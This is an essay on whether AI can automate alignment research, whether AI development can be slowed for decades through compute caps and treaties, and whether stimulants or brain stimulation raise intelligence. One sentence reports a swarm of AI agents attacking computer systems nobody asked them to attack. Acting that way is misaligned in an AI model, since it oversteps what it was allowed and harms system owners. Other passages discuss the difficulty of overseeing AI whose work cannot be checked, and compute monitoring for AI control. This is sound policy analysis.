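In the experiment, Opus 4.8 did useful alignment research cheaply while people kept control of it. This rules out the broad claim that AI can't help with alignment until it is too dangerous to use. Yudkowsky and Soares make a narrower argument, that an AI able to solve alignment where the best people have failed would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answers. The experiment does not refute this argument, because it used problems whose answers a computer can check.

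### Where there is no score

Other parts of alignment have no such tests. These include supervising an AI whose work is too difficult for the supervisor to check, and finding out what a model has learned about the world when its answers may not reveal it. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite, warn that automated research is dangerous on problems like these, because people would miss the AI's mistakes. There is also no test for a failure that nobody has thought of. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than AI's general ability, where feedback is easier to get. In that case, automating research would make the world less safe, even though it helped with alignment.

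Without a score, someone has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can do this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for safety research, and experienced researchers marked them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their marks. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements the researchers felt strongly about, and only pairs of proposals at least two marks apart. The task was to pick the proposal the researchers preferred in each of the 92 remaining pairs.

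The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would be right 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so even the best model did barely better than chance. Almost all the other models also scored within that range. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. The test is too small to show which model has better judgement.

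The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because they had discussed the proposals and the models had not. A commenter estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The "right" answer was whichever proposal the researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the research to check it. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions.

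The 77% agreement among human researchers is less reassuring than it looks. Before the discussions, they agreed with one another 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Talking in pairs and dropping the less confident judgements raised that to 68%, even though the comparison was between researchers from different pairs. Dropping the close calls as well raised it to 77%. If experienced people can't agree on which safety research is promising, they are poorly placed to supervise an AI that does it. Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same about the field. But an hour or so of conversation seems to have improved agreement without any increase in the researchers' intelligence.

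AI also did poorly at judging ideas in tests from other fields of research. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference and compared models' opinions of them with the reviewers' soundness scores. The models were persistently too optimistic. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote from the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose the right topics but seldom proposed the concrete approaches that researchers went on to use. Human experts, who did not know which proposals came from AI, judged the AI proposals least competitive on their chances of success. They gave the lowest ratings to the ideas that no human had pursued, so these were probably not brilliant ideas that everyone had missed.

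Models still struggle even with ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. For now, a plan to have AI solve alignment therefore depends on people to choose the problems and recognise the right answers. That may change quickly, since few of the tests in this field have stayed hard for models for long. But a model could score well on *TASTE* by learning what safety researchers like, and nobody knows whether those preferences are right.

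### AI tools as a form of augmentation

Some people take a middle position and want to use AI to help humans think better, without waiting for biological enhancement. Engelbart had a similar idea, since he counted tools and methods as part of the system to improve. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue for three kinds of tool. The first would help people see what is coming, through forecasting, fact-checking or help with philosophy. The second would help rivals reach agreement, for example by searching for a bargain that suits both sides or by inspecting a weapons site without revealing its secrets. The third would address particular dangers, for example by automating alignment research.

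They hope to bring important tools forward by months, or perhaps years where the market has little interest, but not by decades, because companies will build most of the useful ones anyway. When AI is improving fast, a few months might decide whether a safeguard arrives before the danger it is meant for. A group can usually build such a tool on its own, whereas delaying a harmful one may take wide agreement. They suggest that about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on speeding up these tools now, and that more than half might reasonably do so later.

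This is compatible with a slowdown. A halt to new models would leave the existing ones in use, and better tools for checking treaties might make the halt easier to enforce. But Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that tools for coordination could help a small clique seize power and keep it. Tools that let people commit themselves to carrying out a threat could also be used for extortion.

It is also unclear whether people who use AI become better thinkers or just let it think for them. In a trial published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than pupils with only their books and notes, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers did 127% better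 than the book group in practice and about the same in the exam.

Adults can also learn less when they use AI. In a trial that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published in 2026, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code.

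Both trials measured what beginners learned, which is quite different from what an experienced researcher can achieve while using the tool. A forecaster who predicts better with AI is more useful even if he gets no better at forecasting without it. The distinction matters more for alignment because, if people are going to check AI's work, they need judgement that doesn't come from the AI they are checking.

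## Whether AI can be slowed for long enough

If tsvibt is right that only genetic methods will do, a slowdown would have to last for decades to give augmentation time to work. Governments would have to want it and be able to catch anyone who broke it, and it would have to survive changes of government and steady improvements in computing. During 2026 the political prospects improved a good deal, but the prospects for enforcement got worse.

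### The race

The usual objection is that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them, and that careful companies will lose ground to reckless ones. Grace (2022) collected this objection and many others in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, when people worried about AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it. Her main reply is that racing to build AI makes sense only if the winner would get something worth having.

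Grace imagines two players who each own ten units of value and choose whether to build. Building uses up one of the player's units, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything both players own. The table gives one player's average result.

| What the players do | No risk | 50% risk | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
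| You build, the other holds back | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| You hold back, the other builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

If building AI carries no risk of destruction, each player does best to build it whatever the other does. If destruction is certain, each does best to hold back, even if the other builds it. At a 50% risk, each does best to copy the other, so two players can both hold back if they trust each other and will both build otherwise.

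The same calculation works for other risks. If the other player is holding back, you should too once the risk passes 45%. If destruction means losing 100 units instead of ten, that threshold falls to about 8%. Grace says her numbers are made up, and the real ones might put the world in any of the three columns. But her example shows why people who agree about the rules of the game can still disagree about racing, since someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% are in different columns.

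Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants to stay ahead because he believes that careful developers can make the risk very small and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Grace tried a more detailed model in which AI was fairly safe, with a 7% chance of doom if nobody aligned it, and the rival put all its effort into speed. The best choice was still to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning. That result depends heavily on her assumption that half of one side's safety work also protects the other side, but a rival in a hurry might ignore that work.

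The profit motive is harder to counter. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) writes that companies hope to capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating human labour. Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that AGI would take power from its owners rather than give it to them. But this argument can slow companies only if they come to believe it, and each of them makes money from every step towards AGI.

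### Technologies that people have held back

Grace also argues that restraint is ordinary. Her list of valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons includes nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. One of her best examples is the strep A vaccine. American regulators barred human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Minor obstacles can also delay a technology for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

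These examples refute the claim that people always build whatever is useful. They give less reason to think that a worldwide halt could last for decades. No government feared that a rival would get a strep A vaccine first. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different species, but resumed most of the work under safety rules within about two years. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for most of the next twenty years.

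The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has done better. It has been in force since 1970, and only nine countries have the bomb today. Aguirre cites nuclear controls as a model, and they show that rivals who distrust each other can keep an agreement going for half a century. But the treaty let the countries that already had the bomb keep it, whereas a halt to AI would require the leaders to stop, and they have the most to lose.

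The precedent closest in length is the restraint on altering human heredity. When a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of babies, China sent him to prison, even though no treaty required it to. Grace and Aguirre both use this example, but it is awkward for supporters of augmentation, who need the public to accept something very like what it has so far refused. People uneasy enough about technology to hold AI back for thirty years might well object to enhanced children too.

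### What inspectors could count

Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing power, which comes from specialised chips. Aguirre therefore proposes that governments measure how much computing power companies use and set hard limits on it. One limit would apply to training a model and another to running it, so that nobody could make up for a weaker model by running it much faster. Security features in the chips, like those that lock a stolen phone, could enforce the limits. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

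The plan relies on how few companies can make advanced AI chips. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes most of the world's best AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build, so new chips are fairly easy to track. But inspectors would also have to find the millions of existing chips, which have no built-in locks.

How hard that is depends on how many chips a forbidden project needs. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, manages about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. Allowing 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling gives these rough figures:

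| Size of training run (operations) | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 290 | 400 kilowatts |
| 10^23 | 29 | 40 kilowatts |

A 40-megawatt data centre is hard to hide from satellites or the electricity company, but a 400-kilowatt one would fit inside an ordinary office building.

MIRI's governance researchers drafted an international agreement to limit AI training in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Owners would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the 10^24 limit. The researchers believed the agreement would have been enough to prevent superintelligence at the time. They acknowledged that the political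 will did not exist and that better methods of building AI could make the agreement less effective.

A cap also does nothing about models that people can already download. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with enough chips can run it or train it further, and nobody can recall the copies. The best of these open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind the leading American systems. The later a halt begins, the more capable the models that remain available.

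### When the same result takes fewer chips

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), published by Anthropic's chief science officer on 4 December 2026, makes slowing AI look harder. It reports that better algorithms, rather than bigger computers, have produced most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the state of the art. California's AI safety law of 2025 applies to models above 10^26, so it may miss many of the systems that lawmakers meant it to cover.

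Within hours, LessWrong commenter backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the figures really bad news for agreements that depend on checking computing power. backslashN's example was Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Plan A would make new algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors are watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a dangerous model needs fewer chips than the plan's designers thought, unwatched clusters become a threat sooner. Another commenter concluded that the pause could not last as long.

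Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum, was less alarmed. Kaplan wrote "most", which leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Nesov guessed that the newest methods cut the computing needed to about a third, and that a model as good as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 would take about 10^26 operations. If these guesses are right, a secret project would still need tens of thousands of H100s today.

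The difficulty is much greater over thirty years. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient every year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to build now and the legal limit is 10^24. Someone could build that model within the limit after ln(100) ÷ ln(g) years, where g is the factor by which efficiency multiplies each year.

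| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the model fits under the limit |
|---|---|
| 6 times | 2.6 |
| 3 times | 4.2 |
| 1.5 times | 11 |
| 1.17 times | 29 |

A fixed limit would therefore last about thirty years by itself only if progress in algorithms slowed to roughly 17% a year. A halt would certainly slow that progress, because researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, and Kaplan still describes computing power as perhaps the most important resource they have. But nobody knows how much progress would slow if the large experiments stopped. Governments could instead keep lowering the limit, but they would have to police more and more ordinary computing. At a limit of 10^22 operations, they would have to detect three chips running for 100 days.

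Nuclear inspectors have never had to deal with a threshold that falls to a sixth of its level every year. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount does not shrink each year.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed a different kind of limit in November, based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a newly trained model predicts text. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This would limit gains from better algorithms, which a cap on computing power does not.

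Kaplan objects that loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training, in which a model learns by trial and reward. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. A limit on loss alone might push companies to do more of the later training. Anthropic prefers to combine several measures, including what a finished model can do and the share of research done by AI. None of this would help against a hidden laboratory, because satellites can detect a data centre but can't measure a model's loss.

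### Research that needs no data centre

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, tsvibt divides AGI research into "Red" and "Blue", but warns that the line between them is vague. Red research tries ideas that already work on a much larger scale. It needs big training runs and attracts money and publicity. Blue research looks for new ideas, and people can do much of it by thinking, talking and experimenting on ordinary computers.

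tsvibt thinks Red research is more likely than Blue research to set off an intelligence explosion in any given year, but that Blue research contributes more to reaching AGI in the long run. A cap on computing power therefore addresses the more urgent danger, but it becomes less effective the longer it lasts, because Blue researchers have more time to find a method that works within it. Policymakers planning a thirty-year halt would have to address Blue research, which they could largely ignore if the halt lasted only two years.

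MIRI's draft agreement would ban dangerous research as well as large training runs. Such a law would have to define dangerous research, and a mathematician with a promising idea about learning may not know whether the ban covers it. Inspectors would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and surveillance of the relatively few people with the right skills. Governments have kept weapons research secret for long periods, but usually by employing the scientists. It would be much harder to stop people worldwide from thinking about a subject that universities teach to undergraduates.

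tsvibt also worries about what he calls regulatory escape. Enforcement might work fairly well until researchers get slightly better at avoiding it, and then fail quite suddenly, as has happened with tax evasion and pirated films. Red research has defences of its own. Its data centres are easy to find, but their owners are few, rich and well placed to lobby against any law that would close them.

### The politics in December 2026

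Calls for a slowdown have not turned AI researchers against the whole subject of safety, though many people expected in 2022 that they would. Grace quotes the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who thought researchers would come to see supporters of safety as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter on slowing AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,171 signatories, including Pachocki and Kaplan. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of controlling the pace of automated AI research. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it points out that every company and country is under pressure not to do so alone.

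In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and was alarmed that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, common limits for companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed his call.

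In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible American law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to help improve later ones. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

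Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) took this as a sign of pressure from investors, who had first bought shares in the company that month and had already seen them fall below the original price. Anthropic also put off training its next model from November to January, and was unusually open about the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where American rivals are seldom more than a few months apart.

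Critics attacked the plan from both sides. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that the big companies would write rules that suit them. Karpf (2026) had already asked in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, why the public should let the industry police itself when Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and wrote that Amodei was offering to slow to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, has also called for a pause.

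The American government's position has shifted several times. In September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and take control in January 2027. According to the newsletter Transformer, this made strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

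Polls suggest that voters would accept some delay. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In another survey that year, for the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that superhuman AI should wait until it is proved safe or should never be built. The institute campaigns for that outcome. Neither survey asked people whether they would give up decades of better AI. Few people voted on the issue in the midterms, and the publication Transformer found little sign that AI had decided races outside some local contests.

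China has said more about governing AI than about slowing it. In the summer of 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and published a plan to spread AI through most of its economy by 2030. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes a new hotline on which the two countries can report AI incidents to each other. A hotline could help build trust, but it does not oblige either country to slow AI development. As Grace pointed out in 2022, if only fear of China keeps America from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries do so.

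### Sixty days and thirty years

A 60-day waiting period for each new AI model would delay AI progress by more than 60 days in total, because the wait repeats with every model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated this rule in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that superintelligence arrived about four months later. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are still short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

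Lifland (2026) also used the project's modelling in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, so his similar results are not independent confirmation. He estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's postponement of a training run would delay dangerous AI by only two or three days, since its other research continues. All these figures have large uncertainties, but they would have to be enormous to matter here, because a child conceived today will be 20 in about 7,600 days, counting the pregnancy, and 126 days is less than 2% of that.

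Amodei wants an extra year or two, not decades. He thinks that much extra time for alignment research on today's models could greatly reduce the risk, and that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to learn from. But a pause then would have been useful for augmentation, because biologists could have used the three years since as well as any others, and children born in 2023 would now be three years old.

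Lifland wants much more time than Amodei does, even without augmentation. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as competition with China allowed.

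To last 30 years, a deal to slow AI would need the support of every other major power and of American governments through seven or eight presidential terms. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 36% chance of lasting 20 years and a 21% chance of lasting 30. For an even chance of lasting 30 years, the yearly risk would have to be about 2.3%. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been roughly that durable, and only North Korea has left it. But the risk to an AI treaty would probably rise over time, because cheating would take fewer chips as algorithms improved.

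Amodei's law could still make a longer halt easier to reach. It would put inspectors inside the companies and give a government agency the power to stop a training run, and a halt would need both. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day experiment partly as practice. But the law might also persuade politicians that they had dealt with the problem.

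## Whether drugs or brain stimulation can make people smarter

Augmentation could help during a slowdown of only a year or two if it worked quickly on adults. Drugs and brain stimulation are the obvious candidates, because researchers can take a pill or wear electrodes while they work. Psychologists have tested both on healthy volunteers for decades, so there is plenty of evidence about how much they help.

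### How researchers test for a gain

People who think they have taken a smart drug tend to try harder and feel sharper, whether or not the pill contains anything. Researchers therefore compare the drug with a placebo, a pill that looks the same but has no active ingredient, and neither the volunteers nor the testers know who took which. Brain stimulation studies use a sham session, in which the machine delivers current for perhaps half a minute, long enough to make the scalp tingle, and then switches off.

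People also score higher the second time they take a test of mental ability. Jana Scharfen and colleagues pooled the research in 2018 and found a gain of about a third of an SD, or 5 IQ points, which is more than the average effect of any drug described below. People who test themselves before and after a week on a new pill will therefore usually conclude that it works.

Researchers report a gain as an effect size:

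(average score on the drug − average score on placebo) ÷ standard deviation.

By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. An effect of 0.2 on general ability equals 3 IQ points, but most trials measure something narrower, such as memory for a list of words, and a gain there may not transfer to other tasks. Brain training is an example. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that practising a difficult memory game made people better at reasoning puzzles. Many other groups tried similar training, and in 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues pooled 87 reports. People had improved at the game and at very similar tasks, but their reasoning showed no convincing gain over that of comparison groups who did another activity instead.

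Small effects are also hard to detect. A trial that gives one group the drug and another a placebo needs about 2 × (2.8 ÷ d)² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. That is 25 people per group for an effect of 0.8 and 392 for an effect of 0.2. A crossover trial, in which everyone takes both the drug and the placebo on different days, can detect the smaller effect with about 120 people in all if their scores on the two days are fairly similar. Few of the trials below are that large. A small trial of a weak drug gets a significant result only when the effect looks larger than it is by chance, and journals are more likely to publish significant results, so the average published effect tends to be too high.

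Finally, a treatment may help people who are performing below their best without improving the performance of those already at their best. In *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil’s effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, 11 student pilots stayed awake for 24 hours, and modafinil made them more alert at two and four in the morning. That effect is useful to an air force, but raising people above today's best scientists would require a drug that works on able people who have slept.

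### What stimulants do in the brain

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and amphetamine mainly for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil for narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep during the day. All three drugs raise levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, two chemicals that neurons release to influence one another. Dopamine is important for motivation and reward, and noradrenaline for wakefulness.

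After a neuron releases dopamine, a molecular pump takes it back for reuse. Methylphenidate blocks this pump, so dopamine stays outside the cell for longer. It has a similar but weaker effect on noradrenaline. Dextroamphetamine, the more potent form of amphetamine, also makes neurons release extra dopamine. Modafinil is harder to explain. It inhibits the dopamine pump too, but *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) notes that it also alters levels of glutamate and GABA, the brain's main exciting and calming chemicals.

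The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, keeps information in mind while a person works on it, and it seems to do this badly with too little dopamine or too much. According to *Neuromodulation of prefrontal cortex cognitive function in primates*, overstimulating one type of dopamine receptor in monkeys can quieten the region and shut out new information, so that the animal keeps repeating the same response. A graph of performance against dopamine would then look like an upside-down U. A stimulant should help someone who starts with too little dopamine and harm someone who is already at the best level.

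The evidence for this curve is patchy. The "too much" side is supported by a well-known experiment in which rats had to alternate between the arms of a maze and did worse when researchers overstimulated the receptor in their prefrontal cortex. *Prefrontal dopamine and behavioral flexibility* explains that the evidence for the "too little" side came from drugs that blocked the receptor throughout the body, but that blocking it only in the prefrontal cortex did no harm. In people, the link between natural dopamine levels and working memory rests on two small brain-scanning studies.

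Stimulants may work mostly by waking people up. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) examined brain scans of 5,795 American children aged 8 to 11, of whom 337 had taken a stimulant that morning. The drugs were associated with changes in regions that deal with movement, arousal and reward, and the pattern resembled that of children who slept longer. Attention networks did not differ significantly. Five healthy adults who took methylphenidate for the study showed the same main changes.

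The children's test scores and grades fit this explanation. Children with ADHD did better if they took a stimulant, and children who were short of sleep got better grades if they took one. Well-rested children without ADHD reacted about a tenth of a second faster on the drugs, but their answers were no more accurate and their grades no higher. The drugs were not assigned at random, so families who chose them may have differed in other ways.

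### Single doses in rested adults

The most useful summary of the drug trials is *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which pooled 47 studies in which healthy, rested adults took a single dose. The last column below converts the average effects into IQ points, on the generous assumption that they hold for general ability.

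| Drug | Studies | Average effect (SD) | 95% interval | Equivalent in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 | 1.8 |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 | 3.2, but possibly none |

Reaching tsvibt's target of 105 points above the average would take more than 30 drugs as effective as methylphenidate, and their effects would have to add up perfectly.

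The gains were also limited to particular abilities. Methylphenidate improved recall by 0.43 SD, sustained attention by 0.42 and the ability to hold back a hasty response by 0.27, but had no detectable effect on switching between tasks. Modafinil improved only the ability to replace old information in memory with new (0.28), and that result varied with the studies included in the average.

Even these figures are probably too high. A statistical test found no clear sign of publication bias, but another 22 papers lacked usable data, and Roberts and colleagues say many of them found no effect. Estimates in this field have shrunk before. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites an earlier pooled estimate of 1.4 SD for methylphenidate, based on a handful of memory studies, which is more than three times the later figure for recall. The effect on recall has still held up best in later studies. *Prescription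 Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015) pooled 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine, with 1,409 participants, and Roberts and colleagues quote its estimate for memory after a delay as 0.45 SD. That would help a medical student learn anatomy, but alignment research is not held back by poor memory for facts.

Few trials include anything like an IQ test. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (Repantis, Bovy and colleagues, 2020) included one, a set of puzzles in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Sixteen men took methylphenidate on one day and a placebo on another. They got 74% right on the drug and 68% on the placebo, a difference of about a quarter of an SD. With 16 people, that could easily be luck. A day after studying a list of 72 words, the same men remembered about 21 if they had studied it on the drug and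 14 if they had studied it on the placebo. Modafinil and caffeine, which other volunteers took, did not detectably improve reasoning.

In 2003 Caroline Rae and colleagues gave the food supplement creatine to 45 vegetarians for six weeks and reported a large improvement on reasoning puzzles. Twenty years later Julian Sandkühler and colleagues ran a similar trial with 123 people. They found no clear gain in reasoning and thought any real benefit was probably worth between 1 and 2.5 IQ points.

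### Harder problems

Ruairidh Battleday and Anna-Katharine Brem suggested that simple tests might be too easy to show what modafinil can do for an able person in *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects* (2015), a review of trials published from 1990 to 2014. On basic tests, most studies found better planning and self-control, but only half found better attention, learning or memory, and a few found less creative thinking. Studies with more complex tests found improvements more consistently. The abstract gives no effect sizes, but if Battleday and Brem are right, modafinil should help with really difficult problems.

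Bowman and colleagues tested the drugs on the knapsack problem, in which a person chooses the most valuable set of objects that stays under a weight limit. With 12 objects there are 4,096 possible sets, and no shortcut finds the best one every time. On each of four days, forty adults aged 18 to 35 took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo and tried eight problems twice, with up to four minutes per attempt.

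Participants worked harder on the drugs but did no better. On methylphenidate, they spent 29 seconds longer on each problem and moved objects in or out of the knapsack about six more times. Dextroamphetamine had a similar effect, while modafinil's was smaller and could have been due to chance. People found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change how often they did so. The average value of their knapsacks fell by about 0.3% of the best possible value.

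Bowman and colleagues conclude that the drugs reduced the quality of people's effort, which they measured as the value gained per move. That measure is a little unfair, because anyone who makes extra moves and ends up with the same knapsack scores lower. Their better evidence is that the first full knapsack people assembled on the drugs shared fewer objects with the best one, so their search seems to have been less systematic from the start.

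Participants who gained more than average per move on the placebo tended to gain less than average on each of the drugs, and vice versa. If this reversal is real, stimulants are a poor choice for the people whom supporters of augmentation most want to help. But the trial had only 40 participants and Bowman and colleagues set no hypotheses in advance, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

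Chess players also took longer to think on all three drugs tested in *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017). Andreas Franke and colleagues had 39 men play 15-minute games against a computer set to each player's strength. On the drugs, the players lost more games by running out of time. Over all 3,059 games, the drugs made no difference to the results. Excluding the 183 games lost on time, the players did better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on the placebo.

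ECNP's press release *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017) put the improvement at about 5% per game, roughly the advantage of always playing white. That gain would be worth having, and it agrees with Battleday and Brem's idea. But the estimate excludes games lost on time, and the drugs contributed to those losses, so it leaves out part of the harm while keeping all of the benefit. The fair test would be slow chess, where players have more time to think. Results from slow games would also matter more than results from fast ones, because a researcher working on a problem for months is in no hurry either.

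In the newest trial, *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025), 75 students read four short texts and took a 60-question exam on them the next day. Students who took only placebos averaged 6.4 out of 10, those who took methylphenidate before studying averaged 6.6, and those who took it before the exam averaged 7.0. None of the differences was significant, which is the basis for the title's claim. But with about 25 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect of about 0.8 SD. The difference between 6.4 and 7.0 is about 0.4 SD, twice the average effect that Roberts and colleagues found for methylphenidate, so the trial does not rule out a useful gain.

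Almost all of this evidence comes from single doses, so it shows little about the effects on healthy people who take stimulants every working day for years, whose bodies may adapt to the drug. Sambeth and colleagues list heart problems, dependence and, more rarely, psychosis among the reported harms. Users are also poor judges of the benefit. Kay and colleagues cite research in which high performers did the same or worse on stimulants but believed they had improved.

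### Weak currents and magnetic pulses

Brain stimulation can at least aim at one region, whereas a drug reaches the whole brain. These are the main methods that need no surgery:

| Method | What the device delivers | Proposed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct current | A steady current of 1 or 2 milliamps through pads on the scalp | Neurons under one pad become slightly readier to fire, and those under the other slightly less ready |
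| Alternating current | A weak current that reverses at a chosen rhythm, such as 4 or 60 times a second | Neurons start to fire in time with the rhythm |
| Random noise | A weak current that fluctuates at random, often at 100 to 640 cycles a second | Neurons become more excitable, perhaps because noise pushes faint signals over the threshold for firing |
| Magnetic stimulation | Strong, very short magnetic pulses from a coil held against the head | Neurons fire at once, and repeated pulses leave the region more or less excitable for a while |

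With the electrical methods, the scalp and skull divert most of the current, and the rest shifts a neuron's voltage by only a fraction of a millivolt. A resting neuron needs a shift of about 15 millivolts to fire, so the current can trigger only neurons that were already about to fire, though small effects on millions of neurons might still add up.

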